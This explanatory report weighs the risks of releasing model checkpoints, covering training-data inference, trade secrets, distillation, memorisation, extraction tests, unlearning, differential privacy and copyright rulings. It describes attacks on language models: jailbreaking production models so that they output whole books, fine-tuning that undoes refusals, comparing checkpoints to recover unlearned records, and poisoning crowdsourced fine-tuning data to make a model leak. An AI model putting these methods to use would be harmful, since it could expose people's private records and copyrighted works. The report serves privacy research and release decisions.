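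In September 2025, an outside analyst used the gpt-oss weights to look for signs of which tokens had appeared in the model's training data. All OpenAI models since GPT-4o use versions of the same tokenizer, so the findings might also be evidence about closed models such as GPT-5. The analyst measured the length of each token's row in the 201,088-row embedding table described earlier. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so a row containing only 3 and 4 would have a length of 5.

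The rows for about 936 tokens had lengths near 2. These tokens included reserved markers and bytes that do not occur in valid text, so the model had probably never processed them. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so a row that no example updates would keep shrinking. The rows for "accordingly", "code" and other words common in reasoning and programming had lengths of about 245. The analyst suggested that reinforcement learning on code might have come last in training. Some of the longest rows outside English were for Chinese gambling and adult-website phrases.

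The analyst then asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 of the unusual Chinese tokens and name their language, with four attempts per token. All five models correctly translated a phrase meaning roughly "watch explicit videos for free" at least twice, but they failed completely on many other tokens. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, so it can't work out the meaning from the characters. A correct translation is therefore fairly good evidence that the token appeared in training.

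They are weak evidence of where it appeared. Phrases with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were more likely to be recognised (a rank correlation of 0.448). The phrases could have come from GitHub, where some pages are spam and others list words for moderators to block, but a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common everywhere. Ordinary pages can contain spam too. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in a public dataset with normal text in the middle and gambling advertisements at both ends, where one of GPT-4o's tokens appeared 67 times. A developer could therefore include such phrases in its data without collecting any adult websites.

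The row lengths are even harder to interpret. They can't depend only on how often a token occurs, because rare spam ranks alongside common English words. One reader objected that length mixes many influences, and that the argument from weight decay works only if OpenAI applied weight decay to this table and used a separate table for the model's output. The two tables must be separate, because OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for them together and a single table of 201,088 by 2,880 has 579 million. The model card doesn't specify whether weight decay was applied to this table, and the suggestion that training ended with code is still a guess.

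The weights made it easier to choose which tokens to try, but most of this work did not depend on them. The tokenizer was already public, and the analyst questioned GPT-5 through its API. The analysis found some evidence of spam in the training data, which might embarrass a company but would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

### What two checkpoints reveal

Outsiders can learn more about fine-tuning if they have the model's weights from both before and after it. The difference, $\Delta W$, gives the direction in which training moved the model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for examples whose combined effect on the original model would match this change. They tested the method on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model that had learned to sort news stories into four topics. A fresh copy trained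 on 1,000 matching Wikipedia passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On film reviews, the method reached only 64%, compared with 81% for the real data.

The matching passages were substitutes from outside the original dataset that taught much of the same skill, which might be all a competitor wants. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used similar information to estimate the share of fine-tuning data in each category. Their best estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 10.4 points for the smallest GPT-2. Assuming equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points for BERT. They needed sample texts from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and they have not yet shown that the method works on large models with several stages of training.

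A developer that releases only the final checkpoint of a closed model does not give outsiders the base weights that both methods need. If it released several LoRA versions, it could reveal those weights, because the attack by Horwitz and colleagues uses such versions to recover the base.

One checkpoint can still reveal the rough composition of its pretraining data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes having models generate text from only a start marker, then sorting 5,000 to 10,000 of the resulting texts by subject. Across models with known data, the share of web content in these texts closely followed its share in pretraining, with a correlation of 0.916. The match was weaker for finer features of style. The weights also contain traces of how often particular terms occurred in the data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links this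 frequency to how simply a model represents facts about those terms. A competitor could use these methods to learn that a company used a lot of code or scientific writing, but not which sources it had bought, how it had cleaned them, or which mixtures it had tried and rejected.

### Which of these facts are trade secrets

Companies often call such information a trade secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

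The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A particular combination of parts can be secret even if the individual parts are not, which matters for architectures. Almost every component of gpt-oss came from published research, but before the release a competitor would not have known which ones OpenAI had combined or in what sizes.

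Publishing the weights ends trade-secret protection for everything a reader can find in them, because the information becomes readily accessible and the developer can hardly claim to be keeping it secret. The developer also could not object to most later discoveries, because US law does not count reverse engineering as improper, and the EU directive allows people to study and test a product that its maker has made public. If an outsider worked out the data mixture from published weights, for example, the developer would normally have no trade-secret claim. Information that nobody can work out from the weights, such as the reward rules, can stay protected.

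Trade secret law lets a company show secret information to people who have agreed to keep it confidential, and the agreement is evidence that the company took reasonable measures to protect the secret. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason not to post a checkpoint online, but it is a poor reason to refuse white-box testing by evaluators who will sign such an agreement.

### What weights add for an imitator

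A competitor may care more about copying a model's behavior than about learning how it works. Distillation copies behavior by training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". The basic version requires only an API, which the competitor uses to send many prompts and collect the answers as training data.

With the teacher's weights, the student can learn from more than the chosen words. For each position in the text, training can minimise

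$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. If the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. A student that sees only text usually learns from "Canberra" alone. With the weights, it can learn from all the probabilities, and a competitor can also train it to match the teacher's internal activity.

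The practical advantages are probably larger. An API provider can limit requests, hide the model's reasoning, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A competitor with the weights can generate as much text as its hardware allows without the developer knowing. It may not need distillation at all, since it can use the released model directly. That is the stronger objection to releasing a checkpoint close to a production model.

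Opinion about the value of distillation has changed. In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* described a common view that distilling a model would generally be no cheaper than training one from scratch. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that distillation is much more compute-efficient than training from scratch. He argued that it lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. He wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation.

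Amodei made this statement in response to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. On distillation, he wrote that an authoritarian state's backing matters far more than the release of the resulting weights. He also worried that developers can't monitor the use of open weights or withdraw them, and proposed testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The statement does not explain why Anthropic has kept a particular safety checkpoint private.

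### How quickly the secrets lose their value

The case for secrecy is weaker if competitors will soon catch up anyway. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. By the time a team has written up a safety result and passed peer review, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable as the one the team tested. Competitors would then gain little by copying the older checkpoint.

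A developer's best reply is that its methods outlast its models. OpenAI has used versions of one tokenizer from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and it reused GPT-4o's data filters for gpt-oss. If a year-old checkpoint has the same unpublished architecture as next year's model, releasing it reveals something about both. The developer could also argue that two models with equal test scores may differ greatly in running costs, so an equally capable competitor could still benefit from seeing a more efficient design. And if competitors are close behind partly because they distil closed models, as Amodei argues, the short lag does not show that they could have come this close without benefiting from the secrets behind those models.

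This reply depends on facts that only the developer knows, but the developer can say whether the checkpoint's architecture is already public, and whether a current or planned product still uses it, without disclosing the architecture itself. If the architecture is unpublished and still in use, the developer has a real secret to protect. If the developer has abandoned the design, or built the checkpoint entirely from published parts in ordinary sizes, the architecture is a weak reason to withhold the checkpoint, and the objection has to rest on the model's abilities or its training data.

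## Test how much training data can be recovered from the checkpoint

A developer with no architecture worth hiding may still have a good reason to keep a checkpoint private, because the weights may contain text that belongs to other people or describes them. This reason is stronger the more of that text outsiders could recover, and the developer can measure how much that is before deciding whether to release the checkpoint.

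*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to output the passage. If the model outputs a long passage that was not in the prompt, the passage must have come from the weights, so extraction is good evidence of memorisation. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised the passage, because another prompt might have worked.

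### How weights make the measurement exact

The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Through an interface that returns only text, the tester has to repeat the prompt many times and count the successes. With the weights, the tester can calculate the chance of success directly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

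$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.98, the chance of generating the whole 50-token passage is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. At 0.90 per token, the chance falls to 0.5%. Most sentences can continue in many ways, so a model rarely assigns such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless it has memorised the text. One pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities, so the tester can calculate the chance without generating the passage.

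Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $p$ is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that this threshold does not pick up lucky guesses, they ran the test on books published after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage in one 2025 novel had a $p$ below $10^{-13}$ per cent.

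They then tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each book, they reported its coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one extractable passage. The table gives coverage at three thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

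| Model | Book | Chance of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

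Most of the models had memorised little of most books, and *Sandman Slim* is typical. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost completely, although only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from the model. When Cooper and colleagues gave the same model only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced the entire book with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

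A developer that reports only an average therefore omits what the owner of a particular book or record needs to know. It also can't rely on measurements of another developer's model. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

All these figures are lower bounds. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An outsider who already has several pages of a document may recover much more of it than someone who has only the opening line.

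### What filters and safety training hide

Cooper and colleagues tested models that continue whatever text they receive. A production model answers as an assistant, usually refuses to recite books, and may have a filter that blocks copied text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether production models would still reproduce long passages. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they compared the generated text with the book and counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words in the right order.

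Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, which otherwise refused, but not Gemini or Grok. The main part of the Claude run cost about $120, and the Gemini run cost $2.44. They recovered none of a novel published at the end of July 2025, which none of the models could have memorised.

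Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four models by these percentages, since each comes from a single run and the settings differed. *Harry Potter* was also not typical, as most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 matching words. The later chapters may still be in its weights.

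In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative-writing task, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 samples for every excerpt of a book and measured the share of the book's words that appeared, in any sample, within a matching run of at least five words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single runs of more than 460 words.

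The 85–90% is not comparable with the 95.8% for Claude. Matching five words in a row is much easier than matching 100, and 100 samples give the model many chances to do it. When the fine-tuning books and the test books had different authors, more than three quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of over 50. But Liu and colleagues found that comparisons with unrelated books scored far lower, so chance doesn't explain the result. Runs of more than 50 words also covered a large part of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in such runs.

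Fine-tuning could not have taught the models these books, because the fine-tuning data didn't include them. Liu and colleagues argue that it restored access to text the models had memorised in pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's. Fine-tuning on newly generated stories had little effect. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version scored as high as 92%. The assistant scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning.

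A developer that tests its production service with the filters on is therefore not testing the model it would release. Google's filter blocked some of Gemini's answers in this experiment and lowered its scores for several books. That filter runs on Google's servers, so it would not come with the weights if Google published them. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

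However, keeping weights private does not prevent this kind of extraction, since Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' own APIs. Releasing the weights makes it easier because outsiders can compute exact probabilities and make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The developer also can no longer respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, as it could with a closed one. Anthropic, for example, had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own app by the end of November 2025, though Ahmed and colleagues do not say why.

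### Comparing checkpoints from before and after unlearning

A developer can try to make the model unlearn the sensitive text before release. The most thorough method is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without that text. But an outsider who also has the old checkpoint can use the differences between the two as clues to the removed text.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, use these differences to guess each next token:

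$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

The two $p$ terms are the probabilities that the old and new checkpoints give to a token, and $w$ sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose a medical model is completing a patient's diagnosis. The old checkpoint gives "asthma" 35% and "diabetes" 30%, so on its own it would answer asthma. The new checkpoint gives asthma 40% and diabetes 10%. With $w = 2$, the score for asthma is $0.40 \times (0.35/0.40)^2$, or about 0.31, and for diabetes it is $0.10 \times (0.30/0.10)^2$, or 0.90. Diabetes scores higher because removing the patient's record cut its probability from 30% to 10%.

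The attack requires either both checkpoints or the token probabilities from both, which an outsider might have saved from an earlier API. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the start of each removed text, normally the first half. In their main experiments, they removed a tenth of the fine-tuning data and measured how often they could recover the rest of a removed text exactly:

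| Removed text | Model | New checkpoint only | Old checkpoint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

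They repeated the test on synthetic medical notes, assuming that the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker recovered 14% of the records from the old checkpoint alone, 21% from the old and new checkpoints together, and none from the new checkpoint alone.

Most of the exposure comes from the original checkpoint, and publishing the unlearned one adds to it. A team that has never released the original or offered an API that returns its token probabilities can publish the unlearned checkpoint without enabling this attack. However, readers need the original to judge an unlearning claim, as Lynch and colleagues needed Llama 2 to test the Harry Potter checkpoint. If the removed text is private, the team can't safely publish both checkpoints, but it could let selected testers compare them on its premises.

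These experiments were small, and "exact" meant repeating the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. Two versions of a production model usually differ in many other ways, which might hide the traces of a deletion. Wu and colleagues tried to imitate this by adding unrelated text to the second training run. Even when they added ten times as much text as they had removed, the leakage fell only slightly.

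An outsider may also want to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing a 1.3-billion-parameter model before and after unlearning identified the removed records better than testing the original model alone. In a separate experiment with an image classifier, unlearning some records made many of the remaining ones easier to identify.

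Approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model instead of retraining it, can reveal information about what was removed even without the old checkpoint. Some methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject, and those refusals indicate what the subject was. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used only the model's answers and the data the developer had kept. The attack identified every forgotten person or subject in its tests and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. If a man had asked a company to remove his home address, the model's refusals could reveal that he had made the request.

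### Private data is harder to judge than books

Books are convenient for these tests because researchers can buy a copy and check the model's output against it. Popular books also appear many times online, in whole or in part, and Liu and colleagues found that books with more Goodreads ratings tended to be memorised more. A customer's conversation with a chatbot may appear in the training data only once, so a model is less likely to memorise it. But even one recovered line from that conversation could do harm, and an outsider who recovers it may have no way to confirm that it is genuine.

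A model trained on a licensed collection could become a substitute for buying access to it. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model for finance that the data company Bloomberg trained partly on its own archive and decided not to release. Selling access to data gathered over decades is central to Bloomberg's business. The developers cited research on extracting training data from models and worried that releasing the weights might amount to giving away FinPile, the training collection. They also decided against sharing the model with selected researchers, because someone could leak it. They were also concerned that a model trained on so many press releases and company filings could help people produce convincing imitations.

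The developers were right that extraction was possible, but that does not show how much of FinPile anyone could have recovered. *FlexOlmo* (2025) measured this in a much smaller case. FlexOlmo lets organisations contribute to a shared model by training part of it on their own data and handing over only the weights. Its developers sampled 10,000 documents from a mathematics collection and extracted 1.6% of them from a model trained on that collection. A model that had not been trained on it produced 0.1%, because some mathematical text has only one likely continuation. A loss of about 1.5% might not worry the owner of a large archive of ordinary articles, but it would be unacceptable for medical records, and *FlexOlmo* recommends stronger protection for data of that kind.

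Developers that train on user conversations also have to consider hostile users. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) showed that someone who contributes fine-tuning data can make the model leak more of what other people contributed. With 50 malicious examples, near-verbatim extraction rose to 3.71 times its normal rate for one model and 3.08 times for another. The best filter tested missed most of the malicious examples. The experiments used public datasets of problems and instructions in place of private conversations, so the size of the effect on real chats is uncertain.

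Fine-tuning can also make personal details recoverable again after a model seems to have lost them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained six small open models on names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. They then trained the models on unrelated text until the addresses were harder to recover. Fine-tuning the models on examples they had generated themselves, with no real addresses supplied, raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a controlled comparison, the same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had processed the addresses and had no effect on one that had not.

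An email address is often easy to guess from a name, which probably made recovery easier. Recovery was much weaker when Li and colleagues used random pairings, so a password or an account number may be safer than an address built from a surname. Recovery also fell sharply after deliberate unlearning.

### Differential privacy

Every test so far can find leaks, but none can guarantee that there are no others. Differential privacy is the main technical method that offers a guarantee. It limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one item, $M$ the training process and $S$ any set of possible results:

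$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. If the two sides are nearly equal, nobody can tell from the model whether the item was in the training data, so nobody can recover it either.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning and released with open weights. For each sequence of text, the training program calculates how the sequence would change the weights and scales the change down if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the combined change from the whole batch. The limit stops any one sequence from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. Noise also makes learning harder, so the team used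 large batches of about 518,000 sequences to average it out.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, a result that would have a 1% chance without a particular sequence in the training data has at most about a 7.4% chance with it. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million samples of training text and found no exact or approximate memorisation. They found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared, all of which Google had trained without differential privacy.

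The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. Training can split a long document into several sequences, and it treats repeated sequences as separate items. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. For seven identical sequences, the standard worst-case calculation raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. The guarantee therefore gives little protection to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages. It also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy and which can reveal something about the text used to build it.

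The price is a much weaker model. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress. Differential privacy probably does not account for all of it, because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on scientific topics, an average of 39.5% of what VaultGemma wrote was factually correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

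Differential privacy has to be part of training, so a team can't add it to a finished checkpoint. A team can use it for fine-tuning alone, which takes less compute and makes sense if the base model's data is public and only the fine-tuning data is private. That would suit a safety checkpoint fine-tuned on customers' conversations, but it would not protect private text that the model had already memorised in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

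### What to check before a release

The team should start by listing the text that must not get out, such as licensed archives, user conversations and personal records, and counting how often each item appears in the training data. It can then run these checks on the weights it intends to publish, with all filters off:

- Calculate the chance of each sensitive passage, using prompts of several lengths from 50 tokens to at least 800, and report the worst records as well as the average.
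- Run the same calculation on similar text that the model has never processed. This gives the rate to expect from guessing, like the 0.1% for *FlexOlmo*.
- Fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on harmless text and measure again, since refusals may be hiding what the weights contain.
- If the model has unlearned anything, find out which earlier checkpoints or token probabilities outsiders could already have, and test the two versions together.

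A bad result on any of these tests gives the team a specific reason to withhold the checkpoint, and the team can publish the extraction rate without publishing the recovered text. A good result is harder to interpret. If a team tests a million random passages and recovers none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. VaultGemma's training collection has 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. At that rate, an ordinary model trained on that much text could have as many as about 390,000 extractable passages. The team can reduce this uncertainty by testing all of its most sensitive records instead of a sample.

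Tests of exact wording also miss facts that the model can paraphrase. A model might never reproduce a patient's notes word for word but still correctly answer a question about her illness. For personal data, the team needs to ask such questions and compare the answers with those of a model that was not trained on the notes, because some facts are easy to guess.

Membership tests have a different weakness. A score of 0.5 normally means that the test can't distinguish deleted records from records the model never had, so developers may take it as proof of forgetting. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) retrained small models without the deleted records, so the deletion was genuine. These models scored close to 0.5 on one benchmark but as low as 0.122 on another, because the comparison records there were unsuitable. A score near 0.5 is therefore meaningful only if the team has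 shown that a retrained model would get the same score. On the first benchmark, none of the three approximate unlearning methods tried passed the paper's full test, which also required the model to remain useful.

Better attacks may also appear after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much information about training data outsiders can ultimately get from open weights.

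## Check the rights in the data, the base model and generated training text

A team may have no right to publish its checkpoint, even if it finds that the checkpoint leaks almost nothing. Authors and people described in the training data have rights under copyright and data protection law, even if they have never dealt with the developer. If the team started from somebody else's model, or used one to write training text, it also accepted that model's terms when it downloaded the model or opened an account.

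### Whether the weights contain copies of protected works

Copyright owners control who may copy their work and who may distribute the copies. Developers copy text when they assemble a training set, and courts in several countries are deciding when they need permission for that. Releasing a model also raises the question of whether its weights are themselves a copy of the text it has memorised. If they are, everyone who uploads or downloads the weights copies that text again. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers to that question, one week apart.

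The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its lawyers turned off web search, asked ChatGPT for the words of each song and received clearly recognisable versions. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the judges ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by keeping the lyrics in the models and by showing them to users.

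German law treats any physical recording of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. The judges compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of a recording and are still copies, and to a kind of JPEG picture whose information is scattered through the file. They considered it irrelevant that nobody could locate a lyric in the models, or that the models held only probabilities. OpenAI argued that users can provoke a model into producing lyrics, and demonstrated this with a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose own prompts had simply asked for the lyrics.

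EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. The judges accepted that this exception can cover preparing training data, but they refused to extend it to lyrics that stay in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis.

OpenAI had not published these weights, so the ruling concerned copies on its own servers, some of them in Germany. The judges added that a copy exists even if reading it requires full access to the model's parameters. On this reasoning, refusals, output filters and keeping the weights private don't remove the problem. If a developer withholds a checkpoint because it contains copyrighted text, keeping that checkpoint may already be unlawful in Germany. Publishing the weights would still make the developer's position worse, because every download would create another copy outside its control.

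The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, still listed OpenAI's appeal as pending in September 2026. When the company appealed, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported its objection that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone can simply call up. According to the Hogan Lovells tracker, the judges declined to ask the EU's highest court how to interpret the underlying EU law, although both sides had suggested it.

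GEMA won again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The order (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) bars Suno from storing the songs as model parameters in Germany and from copying them in the United States to train such a model. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the judges regarded a stored work as a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt could retrieve all of it. Suno has said it will appeal. Judging by the case numbers, the same chamber of the Munich court decided both cases, so the second ruling adds little independent support for the first.

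Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims at the end of the trial (Mondaq, *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). Stability's witnesses had given fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place outside the UK, and Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty complained about. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies. The question was whether importing and distributing the model in the UK counted as dealing in such a copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

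The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, accepted that the law can apply to something intangible, such as a file of weights. But the file has to contain a copy, and on the evidence Stable Diffusion's weights never contained one. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes her rejection of the argument that a model becomes an infringing copy because its training involved infringing copies.

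The two courts disagree less than the results suggest, because they had very different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges that the model output the lyrics, whereas the London judge found that the weights stored no photographs. A London court would find it much harder to reach the same conclusion about a language model that can produce a whole novel from its opening words, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*. A developer can't assume that the Getty ruling protects such a model.

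Getty obtained permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* placed the hearing in November 2026. The outcome could matter more for a release than for a closed service. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them. The web version would presumably not infringe, because its customers use a model on foreign servers. If Getty wins, a developer could avoid UK liability by keeping the weights on its own servers, which safety researchers don't want.

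The US Copyright Office took a position between the two courts in a May 2025 report. Its test is whether the model has "retained or memorized substantial protectable expression" from a work, as quoted in Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A model could therefore contain a copy of a novel it has memorised but no copy of another book in its training set. The Office reasoned that people need not be able to read the content directly, provided a machine can reproduce it, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*.

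The Copyright Office's report is not a court decision, so judges don't have to follow it. The Office issued it as a pre-publication version and, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, promised no substantive changes in the final one. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position* calls the report's view of model weights one of its more controversial parts. California judges have differed on that point. In 2023, one called the claim that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works "nonsensical". In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another allowed a claim to continue against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model. On that view, researchers who download a checkpoint could face a claim, as could the team that released it.

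A copy in the weights may still be lawful in the United States under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. The market effect could count against a developer who releases weights if people could get a book from the model instead of buying it. In June 2025, the judge in the Llama case ruled for Meta on fair use. The evidence in that case showed nobody getting Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, which fits the low figures that Cooper and colleagues found for *Sandman Slim*. The copyright owner of a book that the model had memorised much more fully could bring a stronger case.

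The EU's highest court may settle part of the European question. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives responses that infringe copyright, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to. A ruling on liability for responses would also not decide whether a model's weights are copies of the works it was trained on.

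While these cases continue, a team can measure how much of each work its model has memorised, which is relevant because the Munich judges, the London judge and the Copyright Office all considered what the model had kept. If a few famous books account for nearly all the memorised text, copyright is a much stronger reason to remove or license those books than to withhold every checkpoint trained on the collection.

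### Whether the weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about identifiable people. A developer needs a legal basis for publishing a checkpoint that contains personal data, but the GDPR doesn't apply if the checkpoint is anonymous.

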